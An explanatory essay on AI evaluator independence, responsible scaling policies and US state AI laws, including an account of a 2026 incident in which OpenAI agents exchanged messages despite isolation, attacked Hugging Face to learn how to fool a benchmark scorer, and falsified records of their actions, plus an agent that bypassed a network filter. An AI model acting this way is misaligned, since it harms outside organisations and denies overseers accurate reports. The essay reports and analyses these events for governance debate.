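METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have worked with it on assessments and given it free access to models. METR publishes its conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it cannot remove. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it described its early tests as informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal agreements guaranteeing access.

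Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, admitted that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". She mentioned the free access and wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, though not from senior decision-makers, and only if such gifts made up less than half of its funding. By August 2026 METR's donation page had a stricter rule, under which METR refused any gift made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Anthropic's staff are expected to give away billions of dollars, so the rule could cost METR a lot of money.

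Apollo Research has become more commercial. *Apollo Research General Support* records a grant of about $2.2 million from Open Philanthropy, which had also supported Apollo in 2023. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It cited growing demand for its research and evaluations, and set up a separate team to build safety products, beginning with software that monitors AI agents. Apollo also says it evaluated models for all the major AI companies in 2025.

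A business that sells monitoring software could have reasons to please AI companies, if they are its customers, and also to publish alarming results, which make monitoring look necessary. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* commits the company to preventing a "race to the bottom" in the quality of evaluations. This is a sensible fear in a market where developers can choose their own evaluators.

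Alfour complains that METR and others subsidize companies by using charitable and public money to test their models for free. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, explains in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges companies to avoid subsidizing them. But charging doesn't resolve the dispute, because the evaluator then has customers to lose. Accountants have the same problem with their clients, though it is more manageable because the law requires many companies to have an audit, whether or not they like the auditor.

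Undisclosed funding does more obvious harm, as it did to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. In November 2024 Epoch released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of them, far more than any earlier model. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. In January 2025 a LessWrong user complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's funding.

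Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding until around the time of the o3 announcement, and that it should have negotiated harder for openness. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch was holding back, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them. There was no evidence that OpenAI had broken the agreement, but readers of its announcement could not properly judge the result. The public version of o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. That version differed from the one OpenAI had tested, so the lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI's was false, but it does show that Epoch was willing to publish a result unfavorable to its funder.

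### The Hugging Face investigation

A far more serious test came in the summer of 2026, when an evaluator investigated an accident that embarrassed OpenAI, its host. In July OpenAI set thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking exercises, some of which turned out to be impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

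METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the exercises' automatic scorer worked, because they were looking for a general way to fool it. They had also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and had done so on a small scale in about 7 percent of the records METR evaluated. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts METR's figure of roughly 700 agents with the one or two in earlier accounts. Forlini's Fortune article, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reports that OpenAI published its own findings on the same day as METR, 26 August.

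Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had defended moderates against Leahy and Alfour in 2023, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. It allowed them thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private version for OpenAI had more than a hundred. They could tell readers if OpenAI had cut anything important, and they said it had not, apart from the cuts they disclosed in the report.

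METR has publicly asked for better terms than these, in an earlier proposal and in the one The Decoder covered in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

| | What METR has asked companies to allow | What OpenAI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Outside researchers lead or review the whole investigation | METR answered seven agreed questions and did not see OpenAI's report before publication |
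| The models | Investigators can run the models involved | METR could not run the main model, which OpenAI said was also closed to its own researchers |
| Training | Investigators can examine the training data | How the behavior arose in training was outside the agreed questions |
| Wider pattern | Investigators look for similar incidents | Similar incidents were outside the agreed questions |

METR also admitted that it depends on good relations with companies. It had worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident, and it acknowledged that this worry had affected its judgment in drafting and editing, though it stood by its conclusions. Alfour had already reported similar pressure, citing unnamed insiders.

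One LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* refused to call it independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could decline to invite METR next time. The commenter wanted investigators to have powers like those of the US agency that investigates air crashes, granted by law if necessary, but praised METR's work and blamed OpenAI for the terms. Another commenter was alarmed that METR had relied on an OpenAI model to read the records, when copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR had listed this among the investigation's limitations. The model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled it.

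Others pointed out that OpenAI had planned for only two days and had twice invited the team back when the data proved incomplete. The LessWrong editor who featured the report thought having it was much better than having only the company's account.

The report is strong evidence against the claim that evaluators who depend on a company will keep quiet about its failures. It isn't an isolated case. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. But the excluded questions matter a great deal to the argument over a pause. Judging whether OpenAI could prevent another attack requires knowing how training produced this behavior and whether it had happened before. OpenAI could point to an independent investigation without having let outsiders examine either question.

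### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within a company while it develops its models, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research welcomed the idea on 29 September. It argued that nobody could have caught the Hugging Face incident by testing a finished model, because the trouble began much earlier in development. It wants embedded evaluators to have the same access as employees. The next day it proposed that the evaluators assess specific claims the companies make and publish the results.

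Embedding evaluators in the company would remedy the largest weakness in METR's investigation, which was that OpenAI helped choose the questions. With an employee's access, evaluators could trace a problem back to training and run a check like Anthropic's test-awareness experiment themselves. But they would also spend their days among the company's staff and perhaps hope to work there, which would strengthen social ties that Alfour already thought were too close.

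Whether embedded evaluators act as a check depends mostly on what happens when they find something bad. They need the right to publish it, or at least to tell the public that the company has stopped them. METR had that right in August, and it did more for the report's credibility than the absence of payment did. Evaluators also need to keep their access after they publish. If a company can end the arrangement whenever it likes, an evaluator who wants to return next year will be careful about what they publish, even if the company never censors them.

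The company must also claim no more than the evaluators examined. If they tested a model for help with biological weapons, their work is not evidence that it would refuse to take part in a hack. And somebody must be obliged to act on an alarming result. Anthropic took Apollo's advice not to release the early version of Claude Opus 4, but a company in a hurry could have released it anyway. A voluntary promise can secure publication and honest claims while the company keeps it, but only a law can guarantee that the company will let evaluators back in after bad news, or that it will not release a dangerous model it wants to sell.

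## Whether company safety commitments restrain development or stand in for a pause

An alarming test result restrains a company only if somebody has to act on it. Companies have tried to impose that obligation on themselves through responsible scaling policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by GovAI researchers Williams and Freund, eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

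The original design had four steps:

1. The company names a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model dangerous without better protection. An example is significantly helping someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a biological weapon.
2. It tests its models to find out whether they have reached the threshold.
3. It specifies the safeguards such a model needs, such as filters that block dangerous answers and security that stops thieves from copying the model.
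4. If a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the company stops training or withholds the model until they are.

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped to define the higher levels once it knew more about what advanced models could do.

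The fourth step turns a safety plan into a promise to pause. In October 2023, supporters and critics argued over the value of that promise.

### The argument of October 2023

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist who had previously worked at MIRI and had helped draft Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it. He said they should campaign for developers and governments to write that condition into a scaling policy. Someone who wanted a permanent stop could ask for thresholds that no developer could meet. He thought governments did not know how to respond to a demand for a pause alone. He also expected companies to accept limits on future models more readily than limits on products they already sold.

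Hubinger described one way this could end well, in which companies would adopt policies voluntarily and governments would then make them compulsory, which is easier once most of an industry has agreed. Early policies would rely on tests of what a model could do if it tried, which he thought careful engineers could already make reliable. Nobody yet had a reliable test of what a model would choose to do, so the policies would openly leave a gap for one. If interpretability research had not produced that test by the time models might be able to seize control, companies would have to stop and move their staff to interpretability.

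Paul Christiano was more guarded in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He estimated that very good, well-implemented policies might cut the risk of catastrophe tenfold, because strong signs of danger would probably appear first, and developers would then either manage the danger or pause. He put the chance that Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90 percent. But he thought that a lasting global pause that included hardware would reduce the risk further, and that people could reasonably object to calling a 1 percent chance of extinction "responsible". His support depended on his expectation that voluntary policies would make effective regulation more likely, and he wrote that he would have significant reservations if he believed the opposite.

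Holden Karnofsky made a similar prediction in *We're Not Ready*. He thought people who considered the danger remote would never join a campaign to stop now, but hoped they might agree that certain discoveries would justify stopping. He expected governments to treat the companies' policies as a minimum if the public came to demand strict rules. If it did not, he wrote, "it would be a major benefit for industry standards to include conditional pauses". Greg Colbourn, who found Karnofsky's views on the danger very close to his own, asked whether Karnofsky favored scaling policies over an immediate pause because of his financial interest in Anthropic.

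In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023), Siméon Campos, who had been working on AI standards in European and international bodies, compared the new policies with how other dangerous industries handle risk. A nuclear regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, and the operator then has to show that it meets the limit. In the United States, for example, a reactor's design must keep expected core damage to once in 10,000 years. Anthropic had set no such limit. It had written that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive on its own outside the company's control, which Campos pointed out could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. Some forecasters and safety researchers he asked about ASL-3 systems gave estimates of the yearly risk of extinction as high as 5 percent.

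Campos also attacked what he called the "white knight clause". ARC's version allowed a company to keep scaling without adequate safeguards if it believed that less careful rivals were the greater danger. He argued that every company thinks it is one of the careful ones, so the clause cancels the commitment. He acknowledged that Anthropic had adopted only a weak form of the clause. He predicted that companies would not adopt ambitious policies unless governments made them, that they would lobby for weak versions by calling a pause unrealistic, and that legislators would struggle to tell the difference. He had seen no evidence that a weak first version could become a strong one within a few years.

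Hubinger replied that he agreed current policies were insufficient. He thought the important disagreement was over whether enacting them would make better laws easier to pass later. He believed it would, because he expected AI's growing economic importance to give governments many chances to revise their rules.

### How the predictions fared

The early part of Hubinger's plan worked. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Supporters were right that voluntary policies would feed into law, but legislators left out the obligation to stop. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that lawmakers had not come close to requiring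 ambitious safeguards or a pause under any circumstances.

The policies also led to some safety work. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first Anthropic model to need ASL-3 protections, after testers found that it might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic had developed better filters to meet the standard. Karnofsky credits the policy for this, because the filters needed the cooperation of many departments with other priorities, and a public commitment gave them a common goal. He and the company have an interest in saying so, but his account is specific, and he was unsure whether the filters were worth the effort.

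The tests have been less conclusive than their supporters hoped. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that the company supported was also inconclusive, and developers release stronger models before such studies finish. Hubinger had expected tests of ability to be the reliable part of the system. Christiano's tenfold reduction in risk depended on signs of danger clear enough to make a developer stop, but so far the signs have only justified extra precautions.

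Campos's doubts about whether policies would grow stricter look well founded. In 2023 Christiano had specifically praised Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4, and the tests for it, before scaling past ASL-3. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped that promise in March 2025, two months before it activated ASL-3. On 14 May 2025 it also removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. An EA Forum post that month was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, and that the few employees able to steal a model did not much affect the risk. It had strengthened the policy in other ways, for example by adding a threshold in 2024 for models that speed up AI research.

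A commenter who reread Hubinger's post at the start of 2025 found it mostly reasonable but thought its title was wrong about voluntary policies, because companies were unlikely to stop on their own until they reached a broadly reasonable level of safety. The commenter thought policies enforced by international regulation might still be "pauses done right", but saw no likely path to such regulation if powerful AI arrived soon. Hubinger replied that government action had always been the second step of his plan. This is true, which means the plan had stalled at that step.

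### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had presented the earlier policy as a public promise not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new version divides the old requirements into two groups. Anthropic still promises to take some measures whatever its rivals do, including protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The more demanding measures, such as security against hackers working for governments, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

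Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, as news coverage generally reported, but it kept two narrower ones in an appendix. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, those that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields that affect international security. For AI research, Anthropic's working test is whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

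| If Anthropic lacks adequate safeguards and... | Policy from 2024 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| a rival is passing the same threshold with weaker ones | Pause, or lower the requirement, admit the danger and press the US government to act | No duty to pause; Anthropic explains its decision in a published Risk Report |
| it has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Pause | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
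| all rivals with highly capable models have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until it matches them |

Anthropic decides which row applies, and concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure. In 2023, Campos had suggested that companies promise to follow adequate safety measures if all other large developers did so under reliable enforcement. The last row is similar to his proposal but weaker, because it has no enforcement and no outside judge.

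Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on how dangerous its models are and why it has decided to continue. Anthropic must also keep a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and grade itself on them, although it does not treat them as binding. In some circumstances, outside experts must review a Risk Report, and they may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with its staff. Anthropic then revised the policy four more times, reaching version 3.4 on 8 July 2026.

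### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while the rest carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It added that this had not happened yet. It also cited the ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could build alone. The research institute RAND had judged that the highest level of protection for models was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

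Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change for about a year, gave a less flattering reason. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that, within two years, their models would reach thresholds requiring protection from state-backed hackers. He saw no way to build that protection in time without slowing development drastically, perhaps for years. Staff therefore knew that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could badly damage the company, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that none had. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

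Karnofsky's account exposes a flaw in any policy that requires a company to test its own models and stop if they fail, because the testers then have a reason to let the models pass. His remedy was to remove the automatic stop. A pause campaigner could equally propose keeping it and having someone outside the company run the tests.

Karnofsky also wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been one of his main goals for scaling policies. He had wanted them to make companies work harder on safeguards, give regulators something to copy, and build agreement about the risks. This fits his 2023 writing, which also called for regulation. But he thought then that including conditional pauses in industry standards would be a major benefit if political support for regulation was weak. Support was weak in 2026, and he removed the most general of Anthropic's conditional pauses, explaining that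 he had since learned how hard it is to choose binding commitments well. He did not rule out a unilateral pause to sound the alarm, but feared that in the current climate people would see it as crying wolf.

Some of Anthropic's reasoning supports the campaigners. If no company can realistically stop alone, then a company's promise to do so is worth little, and only a law or an agreement among companies can replace it. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested much the same, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Williams and Freund told Anthropic that by its own logic it should be fighting harder for strong regulation.

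### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, accused Anthropic of bad faith in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (1 April 2026). He was glad that Anthropic had admitted the change before it had to act on it. But he argued that people had relied on the old promise when deciding whether to work for or support the company, and that breaking that promise would make later agreements between companies and governments harder to reach.

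Anthropic's defenders point out that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. The first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky conceded that people could easily think Anthropic had firmly committed to pause even if its rivals did not, and that the company was responsible for this impression.

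Mowshowitz shows that some people got the impression that Anthropic's policy was binding from the company's own employees. When a critic complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause, Hubinger accused the critic of not having read the policy and quoted the passage that began "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Oliver Habryka said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. By his account, some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. He also now thinks people should put less trust in the theory behind scaling policies.

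Habryka's recollections would be weak evidence by themselves, but Hubinger's words are on record. A reader who took them at face value would have expected Anthropic to stop if it lacked the safeguards, and would not have guessed that the conditions for stopping might change. Anthropic benefited from that expectation, whether or not anyone there meant to mislead.

Hardly anyone wanted Anthropic to follow the old policy simply because it had promised to. Habryka called the policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but said the company should answer for breaking its word. He wanted Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but thought a pause resulting from an unwise promise would look like an attempt to hold everyone else back. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never believed in the policy, and asked people to notice how often his cynicism about AI companies proved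 correct. Sam Bowman, who works at Anthropic, said the company had misjudged how much progress governments would make by 2026.

Governance researchers were more forgiving. Williams and Freund, who wrote in a personal capacity, disliked the change at first because it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They came to think it was better for the company to admit that it would not pause than to keep a promise it would break or use the exception to avoid. They valued the Risk Reports, especially because these cover some models that the company uses only internally. They still worried that Anthropic would largely be evaluating itself and that other companies would weaken their policies without publishing more in return. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, who had seen an early draft, told TIME that Anthropic "believes it needs to shift into triage mode with its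 safety plans" (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026).

Despite their difference in tone, campaigners and governance researchers mostly agreed that Anthropic would not have paused alone. Williams and Freund gave the company credit for admitting it, while Yudkowsky saw it as one more reason not to rely on companies.

### A mutual pause and the pauses of 2026

In March 2026, the month after Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, campaigners at the Stop the AI Race protest asked for a mutual pause. A company that promises to stop if its rivals stop loses nothing while they carry on, so Anthropic's argument about competition is not a good reason to refuse. Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to matching its rivals' safeguards, but not to joining them in a pause.

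Karnofsky had written the month before that he would not want Anthropic to press on with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible. He doubted that one was possible, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Even if he is right, a company would lose little by publicly offering to pause if others did, and the offer would at least reveal which companies refused.

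The leading companies paused some of their work that summer, but separately and for their own reasons. OpenAI's pauses followed its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week halt to the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests. Its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, reported that the company had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

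Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, with a title close to that of a July open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. He had dismissed a moratorium as extreme in 2023, but now called for companies to coordinate the pace of progress and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic adopted only one of his proposals on its own, admitting embedded evaluators, which does not by itself slow development. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. Mark Zuckerberg implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Karnofsky had predicted roughly this response from some companies.

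OpenAI announced a wider pause later that month, covering further training and testing of its most capable models and any work in which they used tools. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributed the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI paused because its agents had already done something unauthorized. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

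One stoppage seems to have resulted more from a company's safety policy. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its own safety framework, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. This is the sequence that scaling policies promised: a threshold, an inconclusive test, a demand for safeguards and a partial stop. But OpenAI had tightened its controls after the Hugging Face attack, so even here it is hard to separate the policy's influence from the incident's. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, with its hacking abilities restricted.

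The effect of outside pressure is harder to trace. Campaigners had asked for a stop since March 2023 without getting one, while OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their work within weeks of discovering what their own agents had done. Fear of regulators, lawsuits or bad publicity may have influenced how quickly the companies acted and how much they disclosed. Years of warnings may have made a pause seem a natural response to an accident, though the timing is not evidence of this.

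None of the 2026 pauses was the kind campaigners want, because each company chose what to stop and when to restart, and nobody outside could check that it had stopped. They do show that a leading developer can halt important work for a few weeks and still release one of the world's strongest models soon afterwards. This weakens the argument that any unilateral pause is ruinous, but a halt of several weeks sets a developer back far less than the years-long pause Karnofsky thought the old policy might require. In February he predicted that a scaling policy would not lead any leading company to slow down significantly by itself, and the 2026 pauses have not disproved this.

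## Whether modest AI laws lead toward a pause or replace it

American states have begun to regulate the developers of the most advanced AI, though mildly. Their laws mostly require a company to publish and follow a safety plan and to report serious accidents. People who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about whether such laws lead toward a pause or replace it.

One theory is that a weak law builds institutions that a stronger law can use. Officials learn to read safety reports, auditors get practice, and employees find out where to take a complaint. When an accident frightens the public, legislators can tighten the existing law instead of writing a new one in a hurry. Leicht's program of transparency first, supervised auditors next and stricter rules later depends on this theory. So does Hubinger's hope that companies' scaling policies will become compulsory.

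The rival theory is that a weak law gets passed instead of a stronger one. Legislators are reluctant to keep fighting a rich industry, and after one fight they can tell voters they have dealt with AI. Companies can say they are already regulated. Colbourn's objection to modest rules also applies here, since a safety report protects nobody if the company can publish it and carry on as before.

If modest laws lead toward a pause, laws should grow stricter over time, each borrowing from the last. If they replace a pause, advocates should be unable to pass anything stricter than the first law.

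### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Developers would have had to plan against "critical harms", such as mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and pay for a yearly outside audit. They would also have had to be able to shut a model down, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation before anybody was hurt, so a court could have imposed something close to a conditional pause on a single company.

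*SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account on Scott Alexander's blog that relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, describes how the coalition behind it formed. The Center for AI Safety and Encode Justice were concerned about catastrophe. The third sponsor, a progressive economic group, wanted a public computing cluster for academics, and the sponsors combined the two sets of goals. Hollywood actors joined later, some of them more worried about their jobs than about extinction.

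Pause campaigners also worked for SB 1047. In *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047!*, Elmore and De Simone (2024) called it a landmark that would reduce existential risk and warned that industry lobbying might water it down. Elmore also defended it against a Palo Alto councilman in Doom Debates' *SB 1047 AI Regulation Debate* (2024). The bill fell well short of the halt that PauseAI US wanted, so the group's leaders were acting in 2024 on the theory that modest laws lead toward a pause.

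OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement in favor of the bill. Californians favored it by 62 percent to 25 in a poll whose neutral wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the EA Forum, says that more than 4,000 supporters called the governor's office in September.

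The bill passed the state assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the state senate by 29 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His main reason was a version of the second theory. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. The account on Alexander's blog calls this reasoning insincere, since neither side had asked for rules on small models. It attributes the veto to Newsom's debts to wealthy donors, but its sources had only circumstantial evidence for this. A year later, Newsom signed a much weaker law that also focused on the largest developers, which counts against his stated reason for the veto.

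After the veto of SB 1047, some supporters warned the industry that it had rejected the most lenient bill it would ever get, and that anti-technology socialists would write the next one. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed the bill, urged the supporters not to join forces with unions and campaigners against misinformation. He suggested breaking the bill into smaller ones on audits, whistleblowers and transparency, and California has since done roughly that. The supporters' warning took longer to come true, but in 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, proposed something much harsher.

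### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic's behavior during the fight over SB 1047 still divides people who work on AI safety. On 23 July 2024, while the bill was before an assembly committee, Anthropic (2024) wrote that it did not support the bill in its current form. It promised to support the bill if legislators accepted all its amendments, and said it might or might not if they accepted only some.

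Anthropic mainly objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement. The bill at that point let the state sue a company for large penalties because its safety plan was inadequate, even if no accident had happened. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, so the state might well enforce the wrong ones. Applying its own scaling policy to a product for the first time had revealed many ambiguities. It proposed three rules instead:

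1. Companies training models that cost more than $100 million must publish a safety plan, but they decide what it contains.
2. The state punishes a company for failing to publish the plan or for lying about whether it has followed it.
3. If a catastrophe happens and a poor plan contributed to it, the company shares the liability.

Anthropic also wanted to drop the proposed state agency for advanced models and the requirement that cloud companies identify their largest customers, narrow whistleblower protections, and extend the deadline for reporting an accident from 72 hours to 15 days.

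Legislators accepted some of this, removing the agency and narrowing the state's power to act before a disaster, but they kept the 72-hour deadline, the rule for cloud companies and the broad whistleblower protection. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) said the new version was about halfway between the original bill and Anthropic's own proposal. The company thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. Amodei, who signed the letter, also blamed the bill's proponents for much of the opposition, saying they had been slow to remove burdens unrelated to catastrophe.

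Critics say Anthropic lobbied hard to weaken the bill, tried to kill it, and did better than its rivals only because its employees pressed it to. One of the company's defenders called the first claim complicated and the other two false, and argued that Anthropic had tried to turn a strong bill that could not pass into a weaker one that could. A skeptic replied that the full support of a leading AI company would surely have improved the stronger bill's chances.

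The letters confirm that Anthropic asked for a weaker bill and gave qualified support after getting part of what it wanted. They don't support the charge that it tried to kill the bill, which rests on claims about private lobbying. But Anthropic's defense is also hard to test, because Newsom vetoed even the weakened version. Anthropic's supporters had often said that a company worried about safety would use its position to win stronger laws, and anyone who had believed them had fair reason to be disappointed by the July letter.

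### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group to advise him on AI. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that the group included Fei-Fei Li, a prominent opponent of SB 1047, yet mostly recommended policies like the ones Newsom had just rejected. The group avoided any serious discussion of legal liability. Wiener turned its advice into SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

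Large developers must now publish the results of their risk assessments and a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also report serious incidents to the state and give it summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, companies face fines of up to $1 million per violation and may not punish employees who report dangers. The law does not ban releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, as SB 1047 would have, and it does not require an outside audit.

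Encode and two other groups sponsored SB 53. The California Assembly's analysis lists Anthropic, labor groups and AI safety groups among the bill's supporters, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group among its opponents. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls it a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, saying that it preferred federal rules but expected AI to advance before Washington agreed on them. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Amodei said that Anthropic already did what the bill required and argued that other large companies could too.

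SB 53 contains the first two of the three rules that Anthropic proposed in July 2024, but not the third, on liability. Amodei had written to Newsom that the third mattered because, with transparency alone, companies might announce very weak safety practices and face "only the very soft incentive of public disapproval". SB 53 goes somewhat further than that, because it allows fines for companies that break their own published rules, but a company that publishes weak rules has little risk of breaking them.

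In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law could therefore hold Anthropic to its existing policy but could not stop the company from adopting a less demanding one.

Governance groups have not treated the law as sufficient. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls it a first step but says that nobody systematically checks whether companies comply, so the state will have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom admitting that the law "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles, including safety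 and accountability, and found that it met them only partly or vaguely.

These critics raise similar objections to the campaigners, but they draw the first theory's conclusion, that the law's gaps should be filled by adding to it. Someone who holds the second theory would expect the gaps to stay open because the law exists.

### New York's RAISE Act

The best evidence for the second theory comes from New York. In June 2025 the state's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, written by Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. It required developers to write safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Like SB 1047, it also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

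Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that month that the state might impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor, technical violations, which he called a real risk to smaller companies. Bores called this misleading because the bill covered only companies that spent more than $100 million on computing power to train their models. Bores was right about the bill's scope, but Clark's complaint about the size of the fines could still apply to the companies it covered.

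Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Without SB 53 as a model, Hochul might have demanded other changes or vetoed the act, but in this case California's weaker law gave her a reason to weaken New York's.

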